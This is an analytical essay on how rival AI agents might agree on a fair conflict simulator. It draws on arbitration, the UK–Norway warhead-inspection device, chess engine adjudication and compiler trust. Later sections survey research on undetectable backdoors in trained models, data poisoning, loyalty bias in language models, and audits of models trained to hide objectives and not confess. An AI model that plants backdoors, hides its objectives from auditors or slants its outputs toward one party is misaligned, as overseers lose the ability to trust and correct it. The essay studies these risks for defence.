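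In the third row, most failures of shortlisting looked like retaliation. Both players had the same second choice, an obvious compromise. If the first player left it off the shortlist to get its own favourite chosen, the second sometimes chose an option that was worse for both of them. Many first players seem to have expected this, and 42 per cent included the compromise even though a purely selfish player would have left it out. It is unclear whether AI agents would retaliate too. Clifton notes that people generally reject unfair divisions even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that AI systems trained among other agents might acquire similar habits.

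All of these procedures have a more basic limit when used to choose a simulator. If the rivals care only about the verdict, whoever writes the list of candidates decides the result, even though the procedure chooses fairly from that list. The rivals' preferences are then completely opposed, so with five candidates both veto-rank and shortlisting lead to the middle one. So does alternate striking, used in some arbitration cases, in which the parties take turns removing names until one is left. Suppose the candidates give the first country 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Each side eliminates the two that are worst for it, and 0.60 remains. If someone replaces the two lowest candidates with models that give 0.75 and 0.80, the same process leaves 0.70.

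Arbitration agencies avoid part of this problem because they supply the arbitrators' names themselves, and because their clients agree on some things. In records of New Jersey labour disputes from 1985 to 1996, unions and employers often struck the same arbitrators. Arbitrators differ in their fees, expertise and speed, and neither side wants a slow and expensive one. Rivals choosing a simulator could also share some preferences, such as avoiding one that might leak their secrets. But if two candidates' verdicts differ by several points, that difference will probably matter more to the rivals than the preferences they share.

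The theory also assumes that each party knows how the other ranks the candidates. That is reasonable for a union and an employer who have dealt with each other for years, but less so when an AI agent has a secret weapon, because the agent may know better than its rival how each simulator would treat that weapon.

### Drawing a simulator at random

Rivals could instead agree on a pool of simulators and draw one by lot, but both could work out the average result in advance. If three candidates give the first country 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it expects 0.6. If it can add a fourth that gives it 0.9, the average rises to 0.675. A single extreme candidate therefore shifts the expected result more than it would in a procedure that picks the middle.

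If the rivals can nominate as many simulators as they like, each has a reason to flood the pool with ones that favour it. Even if they must nominate equal numbers, each will choose simulators that give it as much as possible. If half the pool always favours the first country and the other half always favours the second, the pool is worth 0.5 to each, whatever their real strengths.

### Combining the rivals' own proposals

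Instead of choosing from a list, each rival could propose its own figure for the first country's chance of winning, and a formula could combine the two. (Simulators that each side builds separately raise further trust problems.) A simple average fails for the same reason as the flooded pool. If the proposals are unrestricted, the first country proposes 1, the second proposes 0, and the average is 0.5. With c/d = 0.1, a country whose true chance is 0.8 would rather fight than accept this. The average prevents war only when each country's true chance is between 0.4 and 0.6, and in that case the rivals could have split the territory equally without a simulator.

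Restricting the proposals does not help much. If both must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, each country proposes the limit that favors it, and the average is 0.6. The countries then argue about the range instead. If the average gives more weight to the better model, they argue about the weights.

The rivals can remove the reward for exaggeration by taking the median of their two proposals and a default fixed beforehand. If the two countries propose 1 and 0 and the default is 0.6, the median is 0.6. Neither country can move the result in its favour, because any proposal on its own side of the default leaves the median unchanged. But the proposals then make no difference, and the rivals have to agree on the default.

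Final-offer selection gives both sides a reason to be moderate. Each proposes a figure, and a neutral judge must adopt whichever is closer to the judge's own estimate, with no option of a compromise. Say the second country proposes a, the first proposes a higher figure b, and the judge's estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Both countries know the distribution but not the estimate itself. The judge adopts b if the estimate lies above the midpoint m = (a + b)/2, so the first country's expected share is

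a + (b − a) × Pr(estimate > m).

If the first country raises b slightly, it gets more when it wins, but it wins less often because the midpoint moves up by half as much. At its best proposal these two effects balance:

Pr(estimate > m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2,

where f is the density of the judge's estimate. The second country's best proposal satisfies the same condition with Pr(estimate < m) on the left. Both conditions can hold only if the two probabilities are equal, so the midpoint must be μ. The gap between the proposals is then

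b − a = 1/f(μ) = √(2π)σ ≈ 2.5σ.

With μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.05, the first country proposes about 0.66 and the second about 0.54, a gap of about 0.125. If the first country proposed 0.70 instead, it would win only about 35 per cent of the time, and its expected share would fall from 0.600 to 0.595.

The two proposals are much closer together than 0 and 1, and the judge only has to decide which of them is closer, which could be easier than building a good simulator. But the method does not correct for a biased judge. If the judge leans towards the second country and μ falls to 0.5, both proposals and the first country's expected share fall by 0.1. A rival that can predict how each potential judge leans will care as much about the choice of judge as it did about the choice of simulator.

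### When the regress stops

The damage from the regress depends on how far apart the candidate simulators are and what happens if the rivals fail to choose. Let g be the difference between the two simulators in units of territory, and suppose they err by equal amounts on either side of the truth. If g is less than 2c, the Chicken game has an equilibrium in which both countries randomise, each holding out with probability g/(2c). They then go to war with probability (g/(2c))², and the regress leaves each worse off by g²/(4c) on average.

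| | Difference g | Cost of war c | Chance of war | Average loss to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts known in advance | 10 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| More costly war | 10 | 20 | 6.25% | 1.25 |
| 60–40 uncertainty about whom a model favours | 2 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

Uncertainty helps a lot because it shrinks the difference the rivals can expect. The prospect of a more damaging war helps because it makes holding out more dangerous, but it doesn't help the rivals decide which simulator to pick. It could also give each rival more reason to commit first, since an opponent with more to lose is more likely to give way. These figures describe only one of the three equilibria. If each country is confident that the other will back down, they are certain to go to war.

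Clifton outlines a way for agents to narrow their disagreement by using what they would lose if they failed to agree. Each commits to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. In the original Chicken game, the countries expect 57.5 and 37.5 on average, so any split that gives the first country between 57.5 and 62.5 is at least as good for both. They can then use a standard bargaining formula to choose a split in that range. Clifton warns that this breaks down if the agents use different formulas or have slightly different estimates of the payoffs. The second problem is serious for rivals who disagree about who would win. A formula that divides the gains from avoiding war equally gives the first country a share equal to its chance of winning, so two countries that estimate that chance differently will get different splits from the same formula.

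A shared default stops the regress if it applies whenever the rivals cannot agree. A country that holds out then gets the default instead of a chance at its favourite simulator, and cannot change the default without the other's consent. The default's predictions must be close enough to both countries' own estimates that neither would rather fight, but it need not be the best simulator available. Riker's point about losers applies here too, because a country that expects to do badly under the default has a reason to attack it before a dispute begins.

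The rivals would find it easiest to agree on a default simulator long before any dispute, when neither knows whom it would favour. But the simulator may be badly out of date by the time they need it. A model agreed on before either side had built its main weapons cannot account for them, and any proposal to update it would reopen the argument over whose strengths should count for more.

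## Would a jointly written simulator be trusted?

Rivals who cannot agree on an existing simulator could write one together. Each would see what goes into it and could block anything it disliked. Nobody seems to have tried this with rival AI agents, so the evidence comes from proposals on mailing lists and forums, from chess software, and from human parties who shared an instrument or a model.

### From specification to approval

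The rivals first need a specification, which lists what the simulator will measure and how the measurements combine. Suppose the two countries define the first country's chance of winning as a weighted average of its share of all computer chips and its share of all factories, with a weight of 0.6 on chips. The first country has 70,000 chips to the second's 30,000, and 45 per cent of the factories. Its chance is

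0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60.

Now suppose that 25,000 of the first country's chips sit idle because it lacks the electricity to run them. If the specification counted only working chips, the first country would have 45,000 out of 75,000, and its chance would fall to 0.54. By getting the second country to accept a definition that includes idle chips, the first country gains 6 units of territory without writing any dishonest code. The second country can read the definition, but it will object only if it thinks to ask about idle chips.

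The countries then have to write the program. If each writes the part that describes its own forces, it knows the subject best but also gains the most from exaggerating. If they swap, each has a reason to understate the other's forces. Instead, each could write the whole program from the same specification, and they could run the two versions on the same inputs. Comparing the outputs would expose a rule that one country planted in its own version, but not a slanted definition in the specification, because both versions would follow it.

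If the two sides divide the work, each reviews what the other has written. Some planted flaws survive even careful reading, and a reviewer who checks each part separately can miss a bias that arises only when the parts run together. For example, one part might ignore any unit with fewer than 100 drones, which looks like a harmless way to save computing time, while another part splits each army into its actual units. If the second country organises its drones in groups of 80, the simulator leaves out its whole force. That country could catch this by running the complete program on forces whose strength both sides know. Reviewers can also cheat by presenting a change that favours them as a correction.

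The countries can easily settle some disputed parameters by observation, such as by watching a factory together and counting the drones it builds in a week. They can't test the weight on chips this way, because the right weight depends on how a war would go. But they can run the program over the disputed range to see how much the weight changes the result. In this example, a weight of 0.4 gives the first country 0.55 and a weight of 0.8 gives it 0.65, the same results as the factory and compute models, so both countries would accept any weight in that range rather than fight.

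Averaging the two sides' values for each parameter rewards exaggeration, as any average does, and can also produce a result that neither side believes. Suppose the first country must win an air battle and then a land battle to win the war. It puts its chances at 0.9 and 0.5, while the second country puts them at 0.5 and 0.9, so both think it has a 0.45 chance of winning the war. If they average their figures for each battle, the simulator multiplies 0.7 by 0.7 and returns 0.49, which gives the first country 4 percentage points more than either side thought it had.

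A country can also bias the simulator through many small choices. If it adjusts ten parameters in its own favour and each moves the verdict by one point, it gains 10 points in total, yet each figure may still look reasonable. The other country can count how many of the choices favour the country that made them. If honest choices were equally likely to favour either side, all ten would do so only about once in a thousand times. This is good evidence of bias but weaker evidence of dishonesty, because a country that sincerely overrates the weapons it knows best would produce the same pattern.

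Finally, both countries approve the finished version. One of them might change a file after the last review, but the other can detect this by comparing copies. It is much harder to tell whether a country that refuses to approve has found a flaw or is holding out for better terms.

### Hidden advantages and unfinished work

A more capable agent can gain an advantage that the weaker one cannot detect. Suppose there are 100 reasonable specifications whose verdicts are normally distributed around the truth, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the stronger agent can privately work out all 100 verdicts, it can propose the specification that suits it best, which on average favours it by about 7.5 points. The weaker agent could review that specification line by line and find nothing wrong, because every part of it is defensible.

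The weaker agent can protect itself by insisting on a model so simple that both agents can work out its verdicts. But a simple model will probably be less accurate, and rivals with a low cost-to-stake ratio can tolerate little error.

Each rival can also refuse whatever it does not understand, but then any disputed choice can stop the project. If the simulator involves 50 such choices and each has a 2 per cent chance of ending in deadlock, the rivals finish it only about 36 per cent of the time. One of them may also prefer not to finish. A country whose chance of winning is rising by 2 points a month gains 2 units of territory from each month of delay, so it has a reason to keep finding faults. Its rival may notice and attack while its own chances are still good.

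### Machines that two AIs build together

Tim Freeman and Wei Dai both proposed on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI, that AIs could cooperate by jointly building a new one. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing agreements, while a merged company has to keep its managers from pursuing their own interests. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would check the new AI as it was built, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

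A jointly built simulator has the same advantage, because rivals who watch its construction do not have to investigate its past. But watching is of limited use to an agent that cannot understand what it sees, and Dai's argument does not cover cases where one builder is much more capable than the other.

In an online discussion of joint construction, a sceptic asked for a version simple enough to program. The reply described a service that takes the text of a program from each player and builds one machine for each distinct text. Players can then hand control of their moves to a machine. In equilibrium they all submit the same program and hand over control, and the program cooperates if everyone has done so. Another suggestion was that, if the second AI fails to transfer its resources, the new machine should act exactly as the first AI would have, so that neither takes a risk by going first.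 Rivals using a simulator could get the same protection by giving its verdict no force until both have bound themselves.

However, the construction service is assumed to be honest, and the players must agree on one program before they submit it. Dai noticed a related problem for minds that merge by modifying themselves. They might need a trusted third party to verify the changes, but there is no third party once only two groups remain.

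Two months later, Dai (2008) pointed out in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two rational AIs may be unwilling to merge into a rational successor but able to agree on an irrational one. A jointly written simulator could have a similar defect, like the compromise over the two battles, which made sense as a bargain but not as a forecast.

Clifton, in a series of essays with Martin and DiGiovanni, describes a more limited successor. In a "value handshake", two AIs build a new system whose goal is to follow a treaty. Such a system could run the simulator and also enforce its verdict, so the loser could not choose to fight anyway. But early AIs may be unable to build one, and an agent that spends time designing a transparent successor may fall dangerously behind a rival that does not. Writing a simulator should be less work than writing a successor, though perhaps not much less.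 Clifton warns that running simulations that require a lot of computation may be the only way to discover how willing very complex agents are to fight.

### The UK–Norway inspection device

Two governments have gone through most of the steps of jointly building a real device. In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began studying how inspectors could confirm that a sealed container holds warhead material without learning anything secret about the warhead. They designed an "information barrier" that measures gamma radiation from the container and compares the result with agreed criteria. It shows a green light if the declared material is present or a red light if it is absent or insufficient, then deletes the data. A conflict simulator that keeps its inputs secret would pose a similar problem, because the rivals would have little except its verdict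 to judge it by.

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) considered joint design essential because a device that reports only a coloured light gives neither side much to check. They built two prototypes from one design, one in each country, using standard commercial parts. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to swap any module and then examine it for alterations. After the measurement, they can examine every module except the one that processes the data. Both prototypes went through an agreed series of tests and worked in an exercise in June 2009, in which Norway played the nuclear power and a cobalt source stood in for plutonium.

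Høibråten (2011), a Norwegian participant, wrote in *NWS and NNWS* that the weapons inspection device is only as good as the trust the parties place in it. The designers kept it as simple as possible, but they still could not confirm that the object presented at the start of an inspection was the declared weapon. A conflict simulator has the same problem, because its designers cannot confirm that the inputs the rivals supply are accurate.

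A second exercise took place in December 2010 at a British weapons establishment, with Norway as the inspector. The two countries had designed the detector together, but Britain controlled the building where the inspectors would use it. Security rules kept the inspectors from learning enough about that building or how the container was made. They could not rule out that the host might "spoof" the measurement, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

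The team wrote two versions of the device's software, one in the programming language Ada and one in assembly code, which is closer to the processor's own instructions, to see which was easier to authenticate. In 2012 they measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland and then modified the device to make it more accurate. By 2015 it could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but it remained a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). Delegates from 13 other countries who met in London in 2011 had widely agreed that jointly trustable systems still needed major technical development.

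Eight years is a long time for two friendly governments with no treaty at stake, especially when they could test the device on plutonium of known composition. Rival AIs would have no sample wars with known results to test a simulator on. Their interests would also be more opposed, although they might work much faster.

The 2015 paper also distinguishes trust in a partner from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating. It warns that people who have worked together for a long time may mistake their trust in each other for confidence that they could detect cheating. AI agents that spend months writing a simulator together could make the same mistake, and their suspicion might fall without the simulator becoming any fairer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that in a separate exercise by the United States and the United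 Kingdom in 2010 and 2011, participants' confidence in the process could be easily disrupted. Later designers have tried dividing the work differently. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* presents a reprogrammable device whose physical parts and built-in software are supplied separately.

### Two simulators that must agree

The rivals could also each build their own simulator instead of writing one together, and treat a result as binding only if both simulators produce it. Neither would have to find a rule hidden in the other's program, because a large bias in one simulator would make the results differ.

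Computer chess tournaments have used this method to end games early. Chess programs, known as engines, evaluate each position in units of a pawn. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) declared a win if both engines' evaluations put the same side ahead by at least 10 pawns for five consecutive moves. A queen is usually valued at nine. From move 35, it declared a draw if both evaluations stayed within 0.08 of a pawn of zero for five moves, with the count restarting after any capture or pawn advance. An earlier version of the draw rule, reported by chess24, applied after move 40 and required evaluations within 0.05.

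The organisers dropped the win rule for the season that began in November 2020. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* records that decisive games then continued to checkmate or until six pieces remained, when a database gives the exact result. The organisers kept the draw rule, which ended 45 per cent of the games in the 2023 final, according to *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023). Viewers have complained that the draw rule stops games in which one side still has chances.

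Agreement is easier in chess than it would be between rival AI agents. Both engines have full information about the board, and the win rule applies only when a game is nearly over, whereas a conflict simulator has to judge a conflict before it starts. Even so, the two engines in the 2020–21 final differed dramatically in their evaluations of four games. An engine also uses its evaluation to choose its moves, so a badly distorted one would make it lose games. Some programmers do distort it slightly, with a setting called contempt that adjusts an engine's evaluations so that it avoids draws. Disagreement is also less serious in chess, because the engines just keep playing, whereas rivals whose simulators disagree may go to war.

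A rival's simulator does not have to fight the war, so its builder can shade it more freely. Suppose honest simulators make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The rivals accept the midpoint of the two results if they are within 10 points of each other, and fight otherwise. Two honest simulators then agree 84 per cent of the time. If one rival shades its simulator by s in its own favour and the other shades by r, the first gains, compared with war,

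A(s + r) × (c + (s − r)d/2)

on average, where A is the chance that the results agree. If the other rival is honest, a little shading improves the terms by more than it reduces the chance of agreement. Both therefore shade, and the table shows how much when each does the best it can given what the other does.

| Cost-to-stake ratio | Shading by each side | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 points | 82% |
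| 0.1 | 2.5 points | 75% |
| 0.02 | 9.6 points | 10% |

The two shadings cancel out at the midpoint, so neither rival gets better terms on average and both fight more often. Shading does little harm when war causes heavy losses, but the method almost never works when those losses are light.

A weaker agent can use this method without understanding the stronger agent's program, but its own simulator will probably be worse. If that simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5, the results agree only 63 per cent of the time even when both sides are honest. Agreement is also weaker evidence if both agents learned from the same research or data, because they may share a mistake that favours one of them.

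### A shared river model without a settlement

Even if both sides accept a model, they may not settle. Alabama, Florida and Georgia have argued and litigated for decades over water from the Apalachicola, Chattahoochee and Flint rivers. Between 1997 and 2003 they tried to negotiate a formula for sharing it. The talks failed, even though by 2000 the basin had a "shared vision" model, the name water planners use for a computer model that the parties help to build.

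Water users then tried without the state governments. In 2008 several of them asked for help bringing the different interests together, according to the U.S. Institute for Environmental Conflict Resolution's *Apalachicola-Chattahoochee-Flint (ACF) River Basin Stakeholder Collaborative Process*. They formed an organisation, ACF Stakeholders, with members from 56 stakeholder groups. Kistenmacher and Georgakakos (2015) describe the modelling tools and assessments their Georgia Tech institute produced for it. In May 2015 the organisation announced that it had raised more than $1.7 million for data and modelling and had unanimously approved a water management plan (ACF Stakeholders, 2015). Georgia Tech (2015) called the plan the first comprehensive consensus plan in the basin's history.

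The modellers worked at a public university in Georgia, one of the three states in the dispute, but members from Alabama and Florida still approved the plan. This suggests that people will sometimes accept a model from the other side's territory if they take part in the work. *Stakeholders reach consensus in troubled waters* says the group did more to overcome distrust than any earlier effort in the basin, but notes that it had no regulatory power. The group could only pass its plan to the governors and the Army Corps of Engineers, and the states had not promised to follow it. Six years later, after the Supreme Court had sided with Georgia, the Florida broadcaster WFSU reported that state and federal officials still had not agreed on how to manage the rivers.

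## Does publishing the simulator show that it is fair?

A rival that did not help write a simulator may still accept it if the builder publishes it and lets the rival look for faults. How much the rival can learn depends on what the builder publishes and whether the simulator follows hand-written rules or contains a trained network.

### What a builder can publish

Programmers write source code, and a compiler (itself a program) translates it into the compiled program that a computer runs. A trained network also involves the data it learned from and the weights that training produced.

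| Published item | What a rival can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Every hand-written rule; how the builder says it trained any network | Whether the compiled program matches the code |
| Training data | Which kinds of conflict are missing, slanted or suspicious | Whether the builder trained on this data and no other |
| Trained weights | The verdict on any input the rival tries | The reasons for that verdict, and the verdicts on other inputs |
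| Compiled program | Exactly what the computer will execute | What most of it is for, since machine code is hard to read |

If the simulator is a language model, the builder also needs to publish the instructions given to it with each case. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company. Two sentences in the instructions stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor, and a document showed that the chief executive's bonus depended on an income target. The results suggest that models reporting to the chief executive tilted their advice to protect the bonus. Publishing the weights would not expose this kind of bias, because the same weights give different advice under different instructions.

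Hand-written rules are much easier to check than a trained network. In the jointly written example, the first country's chance of winning was 0.6 times its share of chips plus 0.4 times its share of factories. A rival that reads this rule knows what the simulator will return for any pair of forces and which number to dispute. A trained network has no such rule to read, so the rival has to test it by running it, and it can't try every input. With ten capabilities on each side and ten levels of each, there are 10²⁰ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3,000 years.

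Random spot checks can easily miss a hidden rule. If the rule affects one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of hitting it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, using the example of a bank that buys a program to judge loan applications. The bank can easily confirm that the program is accurate on typical customers, but its checks will miss errors on rare ones. Rivals who use a simulator once are in a worse position than the bank, because only one verdict matters to them and a good average doesn't help if that verdict is wrong.

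### Exchanging the two sides

Some tests for bias need only the ability to run the simulator. Let x stand for the first side's strengths, y for the second side's, and q(x, y) for the verdict, meaning the first side's chance of winning. If the two sides trade places, each should keep the chance that its forces earned it. An unbiased simulator should therefore satisfy

q(x, y) + q(y, x) = 1.

Suppose the first country's true chance is 0.6, but the simulator adds 0.05 for whichever country appears first. It returns 0.65, and after the countries swap places it returns 0.45 instead of 0.40. The two results sum to 1.10, and the bias is half the excess over 1. If the simulator estimates each chance from 10,000 random runs, sampling error will typically move the sum by about 0.007, so the rivals can easily detect a bias of 0.05.

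The test needs no record of past wars, which makes it especially useful for AI rivals. But the testers have to swap everything that belongs to each side. If the first country's army holds a mountain range and the testers swap the armies but not the mountains, a fair simulator will fail the test. If the simulator is a language model, they also have to swap the names, since the model may be biased towards a name regardless of which forces go with it.

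Rivals can also remove this kind of bias without finding it. They run the simulator both ways and use

[q(x, y) + 1 − q(y, x)]/2.

In the example, this gives (0.65 + 0.55)/2 = 0.60, the true chance. The corrected verdicts always pass the exchange test, whatever network produced them.

Passing does little to show whether the simulator weighs the right things. Suppose the correct weights are 0.6 for chips and 0.4 for factories, but the second country writes the simulator. That country has 55 per cent of the factories but only 30 per cent of the chips, so it gives chips a weight of 0.2 and factories a weight of 0.8.

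| | Share of chips | Share of factories | Verdict, correct weights | Verdict, builder's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country with its own forces | 70% | 45% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| First country with the second's forces | 30% | 55% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Sum | | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both versions pass. For each capability, the two sides' shares add up to 1, so any choice of weights will pass, including one that ignores chips. The first country still loses 10 units of territory, which cancels out the 10 it would save by avoiding a war. The formula treats the two countries identically but undervalues the capability that only one of them has much of.

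### Checking verdicts against past conflicts

To find this kind of bias, the rivals need to compare verdicts with what happened. They could collect past conflicts in which one side had more chips and the other had more factories. For each conflict i, let qᵢ be the simulator's verdict for the chip-rich side, and let oᵢ be 1 if that side won and 0 if it lost. Over n conflicts the average error is

e = (1/n) × Σ(oᵢ − qᵢ).

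A fair simulator makes errors in both directions, so their average, e, should be close to zero. If e is well above zero, chip-rich sides win more often than the simulator predicts. The rivals have to group the conflicts by a capability they disagree about, because a bias against chips could cancel out if they averaged the errors for whichever side the records list first.

Suppose the simulator gave the chip-rich side an even chance in each of 12 comparable conflicts, and that side won eight, about 17 points more often than predicted. If the even odds were right, the chip-rich side would still win eight or more about 19 per cent of the time. If the simulator understated that side's chances by 10 points, so that the true chance was 60 per cent, it would win that many about 44 per cent of the time. This record is therefore only weak evidence for the first country's complaint.

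For verdicts near even odds, the random error in e is about 0.5/√n. The table gives the number of conflicts rivals would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

| Bias | Conflicts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 780 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 |

A rival will tolerate a bias no larger than its cost-to-stake ratio (c/d), so rivals with a lower ratio need more evidence. About 50 comparable wars would be enough to detect an intolerable bias if c/d is 0.2, but the rivals would need thousands if it is 0.02. AI agents have no such wars to consult. They could use war games, cyberattacks or older human conflicts instead, but they would have to agree on how closely these resemble the war they want to avoid.

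Even a long record can fail to show which weights are right. If the side with 70 per cent of the chips always had 70 per cent of the factories too, every choice of weights would give it 0.7 and fit the record equally well, so the builder could pick the weights that suited it. The record may also be unrepresentative, because rivals who agreed about the odds would have tended to settle without fighting.

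Tests of current language models show how much data it can take to expose a mild bias. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies, and asked about the stories in 25 ways. They had no correct answers to compare the responses with, so they tested whether each company's models were more favorable to their own maker than to the other companies. They found strong evidence of this for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none for Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale from 0 (no partiality to the maker) to 1 (complete partiality), xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper say a user would not notice this in ordinary conversation because it shows only in fairly large statistical tests. They could run such tests because news stories are plentiful. They could not tell whether the companies intended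 the bias.

### Clean source code and the program that runs

A rival that has read every line of the simulator's source code still has to trust the compiler. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler can add code that doesn't appear in the source of the program it compiles. He altered a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a password of his own to the compiled version. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever someone compiled it. He could then delete both from the source, and the compiled compiler would keep inserting them even though neither appeared in any code a reviewer would read.

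A rival that supplied the compiler could do the same to a conflict simulator. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who run code they did not entirely create themselves. He suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the code, which rivals may be unable to do. He added that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels of the machine, and almost impossible to detect in the processor's built-in instructions.

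Programmers have since developed two replies. The first, reproducible builds, removes sources of variation such as dates and file locations, so that everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The rivals can each compile the simulator and compare the results. If one rival distributed a compiled program that didn't match the published code, the other would find out. But if both used a compiler like Thompson's, they would get identical copies of an altered simulator.

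The second reply deals with the compiler. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) proposed checking a suspect compiler with an independent one. The checker uses the independent compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result will differ from the suspect file, because different compilers produce different machine code, but it should behave the same way. The checker then uses this result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the second result should match it bit for bit. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the independent compiler contains the same trap.

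Hostile rivals are well placed to use this method because each can bring its own compiler, and neither has a reason to plant a trap that favours the other. They would still have to read the compiler's source code, trust the hardware, and confirm separately that the operator ran the program they had checked.

The method is harder to apply to trained weights. Two honest training runs can produce different weights from the same code and data, for example because the computers add numbers in a different order. A rival that retrains the network and gets a different result can't tell from that alone whether the builder cheated. The rivals would need a training procedure that gives identical results every time, which may be slower, and the weaker rival may lack the resources to repeat it.

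### Alterations that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some tampering with trained networks will escape any efficient test, meaning one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the model. They studied "backdoors", hidden mechanisms that let someone with a secret key change a model's output by making a small change to the input. The builder of a conflict simulator could hold such a key and get the verdict it wanted by very slightly adjusting the forces it declares.

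They proved two kinds of result, and each depends on an assumption from cryptography or computational theory:

- If the tester can only run the model, any model at all can contain a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is also what much of internet security relies on.
- If the tester has the weights and the training data as well, the proofs cover two fairly simple kinds of model. For random Fourier features, they assume that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For networks with one hidden layer, they assume that it is hard to find a faint pattern in a few variables of noisy data, a problem called Sparse PCA.

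Whether someone with full access could always find such alterations in other kinds of network remains open.

These results limit how far testing can reduce a rival's suspicion. If a tampered simulator and an untampered one are equally likely to pass every test the rival can run, passing is not evidence for either. A rival that starts out thinking such tampering is 20 per cent likely should still think so after a million clean tests.

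Rivals could instead try to prevent or disable an alteration. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a builder prove it ran the agreed training procedure correctly, using random numbers it did not choose, such as numbers generated by several servers, at least one of them honest. This would take much more computing than ordinary training. It also works only if the builder supplies just the computing power, because a builder that designs the procedure could influence the result in other ways. They also found that some backdoors survive a little further training after delivery. Adding random noise to the inputs can help, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the builder's adjustments to them might be.

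Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. Their simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 3, and asks the program for 7 + 3, then 5 − 3, then the sum of the two answers. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't have to find out which inputs the program gets wrong, and an attacker would gain nothing by sabotaging 7 + 5 in particular.

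The same idea provably works for trained models if the true answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. The cleaned model's output is then essentially the same whether or not the original contained a backdoor. The method could apply to a conflict simulator if the outcomes of wars followed a formula like the weighted average of chips and factories, but the rivals have no way of knowing whether they do. The method also requires the model to be right about most inputs. A simulator that undervalues chips is wrong in almost every case, so cleaning it this way would leave the bias in place.

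The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also narrows the danger. It considers hidden rules that reach a model only through its training labels (the answers attached to each example). If some number of labelled examples is enough to teach the model such a rule, anyone with the same number can repeat the training and learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no set-up produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not learn.

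The defender needs full access to the model and a supply of examples showing when the rule applies, and a builder would not provide these. Kaneko's result also does not cover rules planted by changing the weights directly or by choosing the randomness used in training, the methods used in the earlier impossibility proofs. Rivals could prevent both by supplying the randomness themselves and checking the training run. They would then have good reason to insist on seeing the data as well as the weights.

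### Audits for hidden goals

Auditors have done better against biases that builders planted without cryptographic tricks. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that tried to discover this hidden objective succeeded. The experiment compared different levels of access to the model. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while tools that pick out recognisable concepts in a network's internal activity could recover the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published later in 2025, reports that an AI investigator also passed the challenge.

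Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied texts. On the hardest group of models, its average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

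Access to the weights helped less than a rival might hope. Tools that examined the model's internal workings sometimes beat ordinary conversation, but they never beat the best tools that only ran the model. The auditor did not always use helpful tools well, and some tools sent it after false leads. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might do better. All the main results come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

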